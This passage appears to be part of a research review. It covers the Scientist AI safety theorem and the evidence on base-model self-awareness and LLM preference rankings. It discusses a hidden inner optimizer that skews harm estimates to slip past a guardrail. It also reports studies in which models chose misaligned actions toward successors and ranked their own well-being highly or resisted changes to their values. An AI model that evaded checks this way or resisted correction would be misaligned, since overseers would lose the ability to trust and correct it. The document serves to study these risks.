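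In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, giving the answer would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.8.

This check relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so answers from a predictor that underestimates harm can pass it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its released answers, taken together, would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit the designers choose. They measure this increase using the exact posterior rather than the unknown truth, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that brings it about won't count as dangerous.

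Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step $t$,

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the predictor at training step $t$ is dangerous, over the randomness in the starting weights and in the training itself. The right side depends on sorting all predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

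The proof takes one line. Write $A$ for the set of dangerous predictors, $B$ for a band and $\nu_0$ for the distribution before training. Then

$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B).$$

The two inequalities follow from the definitions of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$, and the last sum is 1 because every predictor is in exactly one band.

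If at most one predictor in $10^{12}$ is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply it by $10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which could also be true of a method that reliably produced dangerous predictors. The reassurance therefore depends on the claim that the fraction and the multiplier are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it, and they say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

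Even with small numbers, the theorem would limit how dangerous a predictor is without limiting its preferences. A predictor that slightly skewed its forecasts to help one football team would have an outcome preference, but it wouldn't count as dangerous unless the designers had listed that team's victory as a harm.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio compares making them all by chance to winning at go by playing random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred of them, the chance of winning is $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. The paper gives the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 bad turns each, it would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were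 independent, one predictor in $10^{20000}$ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues offer the 1% only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

An appendix makes the same point with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question and, in the simplest case, assumes the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. If 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is below $10^{-849}$.

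A network's errors are not independent, though, because the same weights produce all its answers. One mistaken rule, such as "flattery is harmless", could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in 10,000 had that rule, the dangerous fraction would be about $10^{-4}$, not $10^{-20000}$. The appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises and that many predictors share. So the number of mistakes needed for a harm is a poor guide to how rare dangerous predictors are.

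The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training does not reward or penalise a predictor for what it causes. Training could make dangerous predictors more common only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy or coherence. This removes the most obvious cause of danger, but training on prediction can make very rare behaviour common without rewarding it directly. For example, random moves would almost never beat even the weakest setting of Stockfish, but the small language model trained on chess records usually did, because its training data came from people trying to win.

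Contextualization is supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating such people, but the Predictor would still have to understand how they plan. This raises the same question as before, whether training could turn that understanding into an inner optimizer. Assuming that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small presupposes a favourable answer.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer would either show up in the Explainer's reasons or have to distort many harm estimates, which would raise the loss. But the increase might be tiny. If training weighted $10^{12}$ questions equally and the Predictor's loss were 5 bits higher on each of 10,000 of them, its average loss would rise by only 0.00000005 bits.

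For readers who reject the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, the paper offers a simpler result. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it is safe in the limit if the exact posterior is safe behind the same guardrail. Real training has to stop long before that limit. Whether the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail also needs checking, because small risks from many releases could add up to a large one.

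### Exclusions and outside criticism

The safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, harm from scattered honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might hold knowledge it can't express in words, which its explanations would then leave out. They also say that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's inputs and outputs alone. A buyer who could only ask the Predictor questions would have to trust the developer's account of how it was trained.

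*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others, partly because the bound assumes that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. The 2026 paper keeps a version of this assumption, on the grounds that a sufficiently general programming language can express every known scientific model. That makes the assumption plausible in principle, but being able to express the right theory doesn't help a network with limited computing power find it.

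According to the same critique, no theorem about training can establish that nobody will add a scaffold. Bengio doesn't dispute this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, he explained that one can turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal. The website that chose chess moves by playing out each position worked in much the same way. Bengio is working on an agent of this kind and believes that similar mathematics can make it safe, but the published theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

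*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written before the formal paper, questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. The 2026 design partly answers this objection because the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own announcements. The essay also predicts that Scientist AI will have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Those failures could still occur if the theorem's two assumptions don't hold, or if people build agents on top of the Predictor.

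Other critics doubt that LawZero can build the system in time. According to Wiblin, it had raised about 35 million dollars, while a frontier model would cost billions. Bengio replied that his method can reuse most existing techniques and data, and that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) supports the approach but would add independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor. These safeguards seem wise while nobody can measure $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$.

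In its July announcement, LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In one, researchers would train many networks and search for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but it could still be large if they found none.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) found that language models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior in problems that had a definite one, and stayed consistent over more than ten data points. This makes LawZero's target of approximating a Bayesian posterior look more attainable. However, the study tested ordinary language models and measured how they update beliefs, not whether they have preferences over outcomes.

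### What carries over to a base model

Ordinary pretraining already has the most important feature of LawZero's method, since it uses existing text and doesn't reward a network for what its predictions cause. The proof that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant also applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor of the next token, because it uses only Bayes' rule and a dataset from the past. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a language model trained on human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but add that scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed.

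Given suitable definitions, the theorem's inequality would also hold for base models, but most of the reasons for thinking that its two numbers are small would not apply. LawZero treats coordinated behaviour as rare because random errors seldom line up, but such behaviour is common in human writing. A base model that accurately continues a fraudster's emails will produce a long series of lies that fit together, without making any errors. A base model also has no guardrail, and its loss gives no special weight to questions about harm.

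The Predictor and a base model also treat their own output differently. The Predictor should infer nothing about the past from an answer that the Scaffold has released, because it treats the answer as set from outside. A base model treats the words it has just produced as evidence about who is writing. If it happens to sample a sentence in which the narrator admits to a secret plan, it will continue the text as if the narrator has one. The Predictor also keeps no record of earlier questions, whereas a base model in a sampling loop can carry a plan forward in its own text.

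For these reasons, a proof that Scientist AI works wouldn't show that existing base models are safe. LawZero doesn't intend to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, although it suggests that experiments starting from one could provide evidence about the method. A good result would be encouraging, but a bad one might be due to the earlier training, in which the network learned to imitate people.

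## Do base models know what they are and act as one consistent self?

Pretraining doesn't rule out a network that predicts other people's stories accurately but skews the probabilities in stories it is writing itself. Such a network would have to detect its own text and change its predictions in response. Base models have learned a good deal about language models, and newer ones seem increasingly able to recognise AI-written text. But experiments have found little sign that base models treat their own output differently from anyone else's.

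### Knowledge, recognition and use

"Situational awareness" covers several abilities that should be distinguished. One is factual knowledge, which lets a model complete an article about how companies train chatbots. Another is recognition, which lets a model infer from a page of text that a language model wrote the text. A third is using that inference, which means choosing different outputs because the model itself is producing the text.

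A model can have factual knowledge about something without having preferences about it. For example, it can know how companies test chatbots without wanting to pass the tests.

Recognising a text's author changes a model's output, because a chatbot's reply continues differently from a nurse's. But this adjustment is ordinary prediction, which pretraining rewards. A network may recognise a story as its own and still give "yes" and "no" their true odds. The network uses information about itself only if it raises the odds of "yes" because that answer makes the rest of the story easier to write. The odds depend on the output's effects only in that case.

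Even use isn't proof of a preference, since a network could become more confident whenever it reads its own words without favouring any outcome.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related distinction between third-party and first-party understanding. A model may know how developers evaluate language models but be unable to apply this knowledge to the evaluation it is undergoing. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary Brad Pitt who wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, but he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. The online *Self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal* suggests testing for this by teaching a model new facts about what a model of its name should do, then checking whether it does those things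 or only answers questions about them.

### Answering as Pangolin

Berglund and colleagues count a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that this applies to itself. In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best a weak form of this awareness, limited to some of the factual knowledge. They therefore tested a simpler ability that they considered a building block of situational awareness, acting on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention.

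Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt asked Pangolin a question in English, and the model passed if it replied in German. After training on up to 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6% right across the seven chatbots, which the researchers didn't consider a real improvement on the 2% it got without fine-tuning. With 300 different paraphrases instead of copies, it got 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best score was 9%.

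Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model knows the facts, not that it uses them. The prompt indicates that Pangolin is speaking, so a model can pass by predicting what Pangolin would write, without concluding that it is Pangolin.

In another experiment, the same facts made a large difference once reinforcement learning began. Berglund and colleagues rewarded LLaMA-7B for writing positive film reviews, and added a much larger reward, which the prompt didn't mention, for writing in German. After 500 updates, versions that had trained on the description of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time, while versions that hadn't trained on it never did. The versions that learned to reply in German tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot. So a fact that doesn't change a base model's behavior may still affect what it learns in later training.

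Laine and colleagues published a broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) says it has seven categories of task and over 13,000 questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one task that tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic assistant, inferred from another prompt that it was part of a study of self-awareness in AI, although the prompt didn't mention a study.

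Such questions suit assistants better than base models. A base model may continue the instruction about German with another instruction, since test questions often come in lists. If it does reply in German, it may only have inferred that the page is a transcript of somebody talking to a chatbot. That guess about the character would be correct, but we can't tell from the score whether the network applies it to itself. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have learned a great deal about AI systems and still write the reply of a human taking the test.

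### Text that AI systems have written

When Berglund and colleagues ran their tests, chatbots were new and most training text predated them. Base models now train on a lot of text by and about AI systems. If this text were enough to teach a model what it is, newer base models should start to speak as AIs without any post-training.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested this on two small base models at many training checkpoints. Pythia-410M was trained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2 1B's training text includes some. Šekrst had each model continue questions and statements about inner life in five framings. In one, the prompt was just the question, such as "Are you conscious?", and in another it was a story in which someone asks a chatbot.

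Pythia wrote as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and on inspection all 62 were accidents. It was more likely to answer as someone being interviewed by a reporter. OLMo wrote as an AI 765 times over its pretraining, but 74% of those came from the story framing. When Šekrst asked the question directly, the rate was 0.8%. OLMo had clearly learned about chatbots, since 29% of all its continuations referred to one in the third person. It could write a chatbot's lines when the text called for a chatbot, but it didn't take "you" in a question to mean a chatbot.

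After four trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo's rate of first-person AI statements was 1.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations raised it to 31%. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in those conversations, compared with 0.28 times in a corpus much like OLMo's pretraining text. But the fine-tuning had mostly taught the model how to write the assistant's turn, because the rate in the finished assistant fell from 34% to 5% when Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

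Both models are tiny by current standards, and there is some evidence that newer base models differ. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of nine base models. Models whose training data ended later more readily took on an AI identity from the style of a text, probably because later data contains more AI writing. OLMo-3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. A model can learn from data like this what Claude's prose looks like and that the author of such prose calls itself Claude.

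This is recognition, and it seems to be improving, but the model identifies the likely author of the text. If a base model other than Claude signs a text "Claude", it has predicted well but misidentified itself. Assistants make the same kind of mistake. Another post, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, says that after ChatGPT came out, virtually any model trained to be an assistant identified OpenAI as its developer.

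Recognition can have serious effects even if the network has no preferences. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding about 1% of invented documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, but that increase didn't carry over to questions on topics the documents hadn't covered.

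These figures measure what the network predicts an AI assistant would do. As a base model recognises more text as AI-written, it will apply this prediction more often, including to its own output. That makes the assistant's character important, but it isn't evidence that the network has preferences about its successor.

### Does a model react to its own writing?

The most direct evidence on whether models use knowledge of their own authorship comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey's *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). They reasoned that a model gains nothing in pretraining from noticing its own output, because it never sees any. A model that writes its own replies might benefit from knowing that it is the author. It would not have to allow for everything another author might say next, so it could be more certain of what follows.

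They measured certainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is the log loss that the model expects on the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%.

The post-trained ("instruct") version of Llama-3.1-70B and four other post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to make good coffee. G. and Lindsey then gave Llama all the answers and recorded its entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, at each token. Its entropy was markedly lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn, but it also appeared when they were in the user's turn or had no chat formatting. When the other four models were given the answers, each also had the lowest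 entropy on its own, so Llama's prose wasn't simply easier to predict. The effect grew with model size, from none at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama showed almost no gap on the same answers. But the answers counted as Llama's own seem to come from the instruct version, which weakens the comparison. The base model may have treated them like any other text because it hadn't written them.

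G. and Lindsey's results for OLMo-3 32B avoid this problem, since each checkpoint read answers that it had written itself:

| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No real difference from other models' text | No real difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | More certain | Less certain |
| After preference training (DPO) | More certain | More certain |
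| After reinforcement learning | More certain, by a wider margin | More certain, by a wider margin |

The effect begins with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the network to predict text it didn't write. So a model can learn to react to its own writing without training on any of it. The label "base model" doesn't reliably show that a model lacks the effect, since mid-training may already include text like that used in fine-tuning.

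G. and Lindsey can't fully explain the effect, but they found part of a mechanism. Let $S$ be the model's surprise at a token, meaning the log loss on that token. The entropy of the next prediction then changes roughly according to

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The model becomes less certain about the next token after a token with higher surprisal than expected, and more certain after one with lower surprisal. The sensitivity $a$ to this difference is similar in the base and instruct models. But $\beta$ is close to zero in the base model and strongly negative in the instruct model when it uses its chat format, so in that format the instruct model becomes more certain even after a token whose surprisal is exactly as expected.

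The base model can therefore react to its own text in one situation, when the sampling program picks likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities specify. The text is then more predictable, and the model's entropy falls as it writes. When the program samples exactly from the probabilities, entropy stays roughly flat. This looks like a response to predictable text in general, which doesn't require the model to know who wrote it.

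### Thinking of a food

If a model treats an answer as its own, it might also settle on what to say before it starts. G. and Lindsey gave the base and instruct versions of Llama eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the instruct model's most common topic came up much more often than the base model's did, and the instruct model named fewer topics. The base model's wider spread is what one would expect of a predictor trained on many authors.

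They then started the model's answer with the words "Haggis is", after either a request to describe haggis or an open request to think of a food. In all eight cases, the instruct model was less certain over the rest of its answer when the request was open. This fits the idea that the supplied words had interrupted another plan.

In the base model, the difference was reversed, and the model was more certain after the open request. G. and Lindsey suggest that the opening narrowed an otherwise wide choice. This would explain why entropy was lower than with no opening, but not obviously why it was lower than after a direct request for haggis. Whatever the reason, the base model showed no sign of having a plan that the opening could interrupt.

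The instruct model could also report, when asked, that someone else had started its answer. For five topics where it did so reliably, G. and Lindsey replaced the internal results it had stored for the open request with those for the specific one. The reports almost disappeared, as expected if the model compares its answer with a stored intention. The part of the replacement that caused this was unrelated to the model's internal record of surprise. A model could therefore be more certain on its own text without being able to say that a text isn't its own, or the reverse.

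### What the missing effect leaves open

Base models also seem to lack other kinds of self-knowledge. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites earlier work in which the instruct version of Llama-3-8B could pick out its own writing in a range of tasks, while the base version did poorly.

In a test described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The base version of Gemma3-27B answered yes in about 40% of trials, whether or not they had added a pattern. At one injection strength, the instruct version detected 11% of the patterns with no false alarms. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, likewise found no base model whose detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate.

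Together, these results support the view that pretraining doesn't by default produce a network that responds to being the author of a text. That makes it less likely that a network has one set of odds for other people's stories and another for its own.

Base models may still be able to steer. G. and Lindsey note that the models they tested were well behind the frontier and that their prompts were simple. They didn't test long runs in which a model's own words alternate with files and the output of software tools, as they often do when people use language models now. Since the effect in instruct models grows with size, a weak version might also appear in larger base models.

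Average entropy is also insensitive to rare changes in a model's predictions. Suppose a base model recognised its own stories and shifted one prediction in a thousand from 50% to 90%. Entropy at that token would fall from 0.69 to 0.33, but the average over all tokens would fall by only 0.0004. An experiment with 20 questions would miss this, even if the shifted predictions determined how each story ended.

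Base models may also need little further training to gain the missing abilities. OLMo-3.1 32B could not detect injected patterns after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after DPO, a form of preference training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that the ability appeared when DPO was applied directly to the base model. A developer who gives a base model a little preference training should therefore not assume that earlier results for the base model still apply.

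Asking a model whether it wrote something isn't a good alternative. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten recent assistants which of ten models had written a text. The assistants were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and nearly always named a GPT or Claude model. If capable assistants fail when asked outright, the same failure in a base model is weak evidence of what it can recognise.

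Even when an instruct model recognises its own writing, the self it recognises may be a character. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in various roles, then asked it, in its ordinary assistant role, whether it had written each summary. It claimed over 85% of the summaries it had written as the assistant, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. It claimed summaries by the base model about as often. The same weights had produced the pirate's summaries, so the model was judging whether a text sounded like the assistant.

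### One character or one network

Researchers can also look for a consistent self in a model's choices. A base model that has just read half an interview with a miser will keep answering like a miser, choosing money over company each time the interviewer offers a choice between them. Speakers in most documents stay in character, so an accurate predictor keeps them in character too. Given half an interview with a philanthropist, the same network will give equally consistent generous answers. Consistency within one prompt therefore shows that the character is stable.

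Continuations of unrelated prompts have no character in common, only the network that wrote them, so a bias across them would be evidence about the network, unlike a thousand answers from the miser. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 passages from novels, emails and court records in which a company is about to survive or close, and people's own continuations are split evenly between the two outcomes. If the base model continues each passage once and the company survives in 53% of them, chance is a poor explanation, because the standard error is half a percentage point. The result wouldn't prove a preference, though, because the network might just have learned to overuse happy endings.

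Base models show little consistency even across different ways of asking the same thing. At the end of pretraining, the base version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 41% of Šekrst's samples when asked plainly, and claimed to be conscious in 30%. When the prompt first stated that the model had no inner life, denials rose to 54%. Across five framings of the question, the gap between the highest and lowest denial rates grew from 0.4 points before training to over 31 points after the first billion tokens and 43 points at the end. Some variation is expected, because some of the framings ask for different things, such as a story.

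Post-training made the model more likely to deny consciousness but no more consistent. Telling the finished assistant that it had no inner life raised its denials from 59% to 92%, a larger change than in the base model. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the assistant described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with activities such as jogging in the park and walking by the river.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, found more consistency. They gave 206 open models, 82 of them base models, a questionnaire of 48 statements, with each statement in a fresh context so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They calculated whether models that agreed with one statement about a topic such as distress or loss of control also tended to agree with the others. On a scale where 1 means the answers go together perfectly,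 the base models scored 0.62 and the post-trained models 0.87.

Base models' answers are therefore somewhat consistent across separate prompts. But a base model could answer only with a number, whereas the post-trained models replied in their chat format, which may account for part of the difference between them. The 0.62 may also reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. Twenty of the 24 statements on this scale are worded in the same direction, so a model with that habit would look consistent regardless of their content. Plisiecki and colleagues found that scores were closely tied to a general tendency to agree.

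Separate prompts can also be related. Every prompt in this questionnaire instructed the model to answer as itself, in the same format, so they may all have evoked the same character. Forced-choice tests, where researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, have the same weakness.

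## Do consistent choices between outcomes show that a model has preferences?

Consistent choices show that a model's answers follow a ranking, but not that the network wants the outcomes at the top of it. Predicting one consistent character would also produce a ranking, as would repeating opinions that recur in the training text. Nearly all published tests used post-trained assistants, and the few results from base models are too unclear to support a claim about what those models prefer.

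### Turning answers into a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. Their list of 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with "A" for one outcome or "B" for the other. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders because some models favour one letter.

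Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak, and a kayak over a parrot. If it also chooses the horse over the parrot, its answers fit the ranking horse, kayak, parrot. If it chooses the parrot over the horse, its answers form a cycle, and no ranking fits them because each outcome loses to one of the others. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight patterns, and two are cycles. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models.

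A model may give different answers to the same question, so they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. To find how often the model should choose $x$ over $y$, one first divides the gap between their means by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the horse has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$ of the time. The researchers find the means and variances that best reproduce the model's answers, then check whether they predict choices left out of the fit. This check makes the result more informative than a utility function written after the fact, which can fit any behaviour.

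Still, a program that always chose the longer of two sentences would pass the same tests. Its choices would contain no cycles, and a fitted ranking would predict them very well, but the program would have no preference between the outcomes the sentences describe.

### What the rankings contained

More capable models gave more decisive answers that fit a ranking of the outcomes better, and their choices between gambles were closer to those of an agent that maximizes expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. On these questions, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

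Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. By the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their values had changed, but they also disliked outcomes that gave them coercive power.

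GPT-4o never stated these exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues inferred them by fitting a curve for each group,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$ but their values of $b$ differ by 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth $e^{0.5/a}$ lives in the other. That is 1.6 lives when $a = 1$, but 9.7 when $a = 0.22$. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it favours it only mildly and takes little notice of how many people survive.

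### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such rankings stay consistent when the options change slightly. They took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a brief dip. They kept 100 ladders after checking that another model, GPT-5.5, could put the steps in the intended order.

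Each model then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a milder recession over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a more severe one over the same alternative. Ajayi and colleagues found that an average of 59.5% of the resulting seven-point curves never fell, across 16 configurations of ten models. The table gives the results for the models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

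| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models weren't always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning usually raised coherence, though it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

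When Ajayi and colleagues showed the models two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model may choose a brief dip over a slump, the slump over some third outcome, and the third outcome over the brief dip. Such cycles were rare in the earlier study.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Each curve should rise at all six steps, and a fall at any of them counts as a failure. If falls occurred independently, a score of 59.5% would mean a fall at about one step in twelve. Neighbouring steps are also close in value, so a small inconsistency can reverse their order. The outcomes in most random triples, drawn from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids, are much further apart in value.

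In another respect, the score is too generous because it counts a flat curve as a pass. A model that always prefers the same alternative to a recession, however mild the recession, gets full marks for that curve. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the lowest share of curves with a statistically reliable rise, 58%, so some of its passes were probably flat curves. Both studies show that an assistant's answers are far from random, but neither justifies treating its ranking as exact.

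### Offering models what they prefer

If a model wanted the outcomes it ranks highly, it might work harder to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven instruction-tuned models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted each model's rankings in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. On average, these 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that weren't used to fit them.

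They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

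Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger gap in utility made no clear difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

The models could write better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for maximum effort and kept the prize the same, the entries with the plea won 76.8% of the time. Entries won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". Entries written for a harmful prize won only 40.5% of the time against entries written for no stated prize. The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and a consequence mentioned in the prompt could affect the writing.

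This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as strong incentives for assistants doing this kind of work. It doesn't exclude a small effect, especially since no majority of judges favored either entry in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. A model may also treat the sponsor as fictional, so it could still have a preference that it acts on only when it expects a real effect.

A positive result would have been ambiguous too. Someone who could save a thousand lives by winning would probably write more carefully, so a network predicting that person's entry would write a better one. The effect of "world-class" can also be explained without a motive, just as the chess network Maia-2 plays better moves when its input specifies a stronger player.

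The gap between choices and behaviour also varies with the type of behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated preferences predict donation advice, refusals and task performance. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, advice and refusals followed the preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice is much like answering a forced-choice question, since both involve naming the better option. Researchers should therefore predict an assistant's decisions by observing similar decisions, rather than relying on its stated preferences.

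### Four base models and no clear ranking

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and Zhou and Ackerman tested only instruction-tuned ones. But two other studies tested a total of four base models with forced-choice questions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave survey questions to the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. All three chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues declined to treat these answers as evidence of values, because nobody had trained the models to answer in the required format.

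Assistants also favour one letter when they have no clear preference, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how assistants express indifference. The researchers found that the rankings fit better when they averaged over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. The same averaging would make a base model look indifferent, even if it chose the first option only because such a page is likely to continue that way.

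A ranking could also be hidden under such a habit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when the answer is a single token, the gap between the network's raw scores for the permitted tokens completely determines its choice. Write this gap as $h + d$, where $h$ is the habit of choosing the first option and $d$ is the effect of what the options describe. With the horse first, the model answers "A" with probability

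$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h+d)}}.$$

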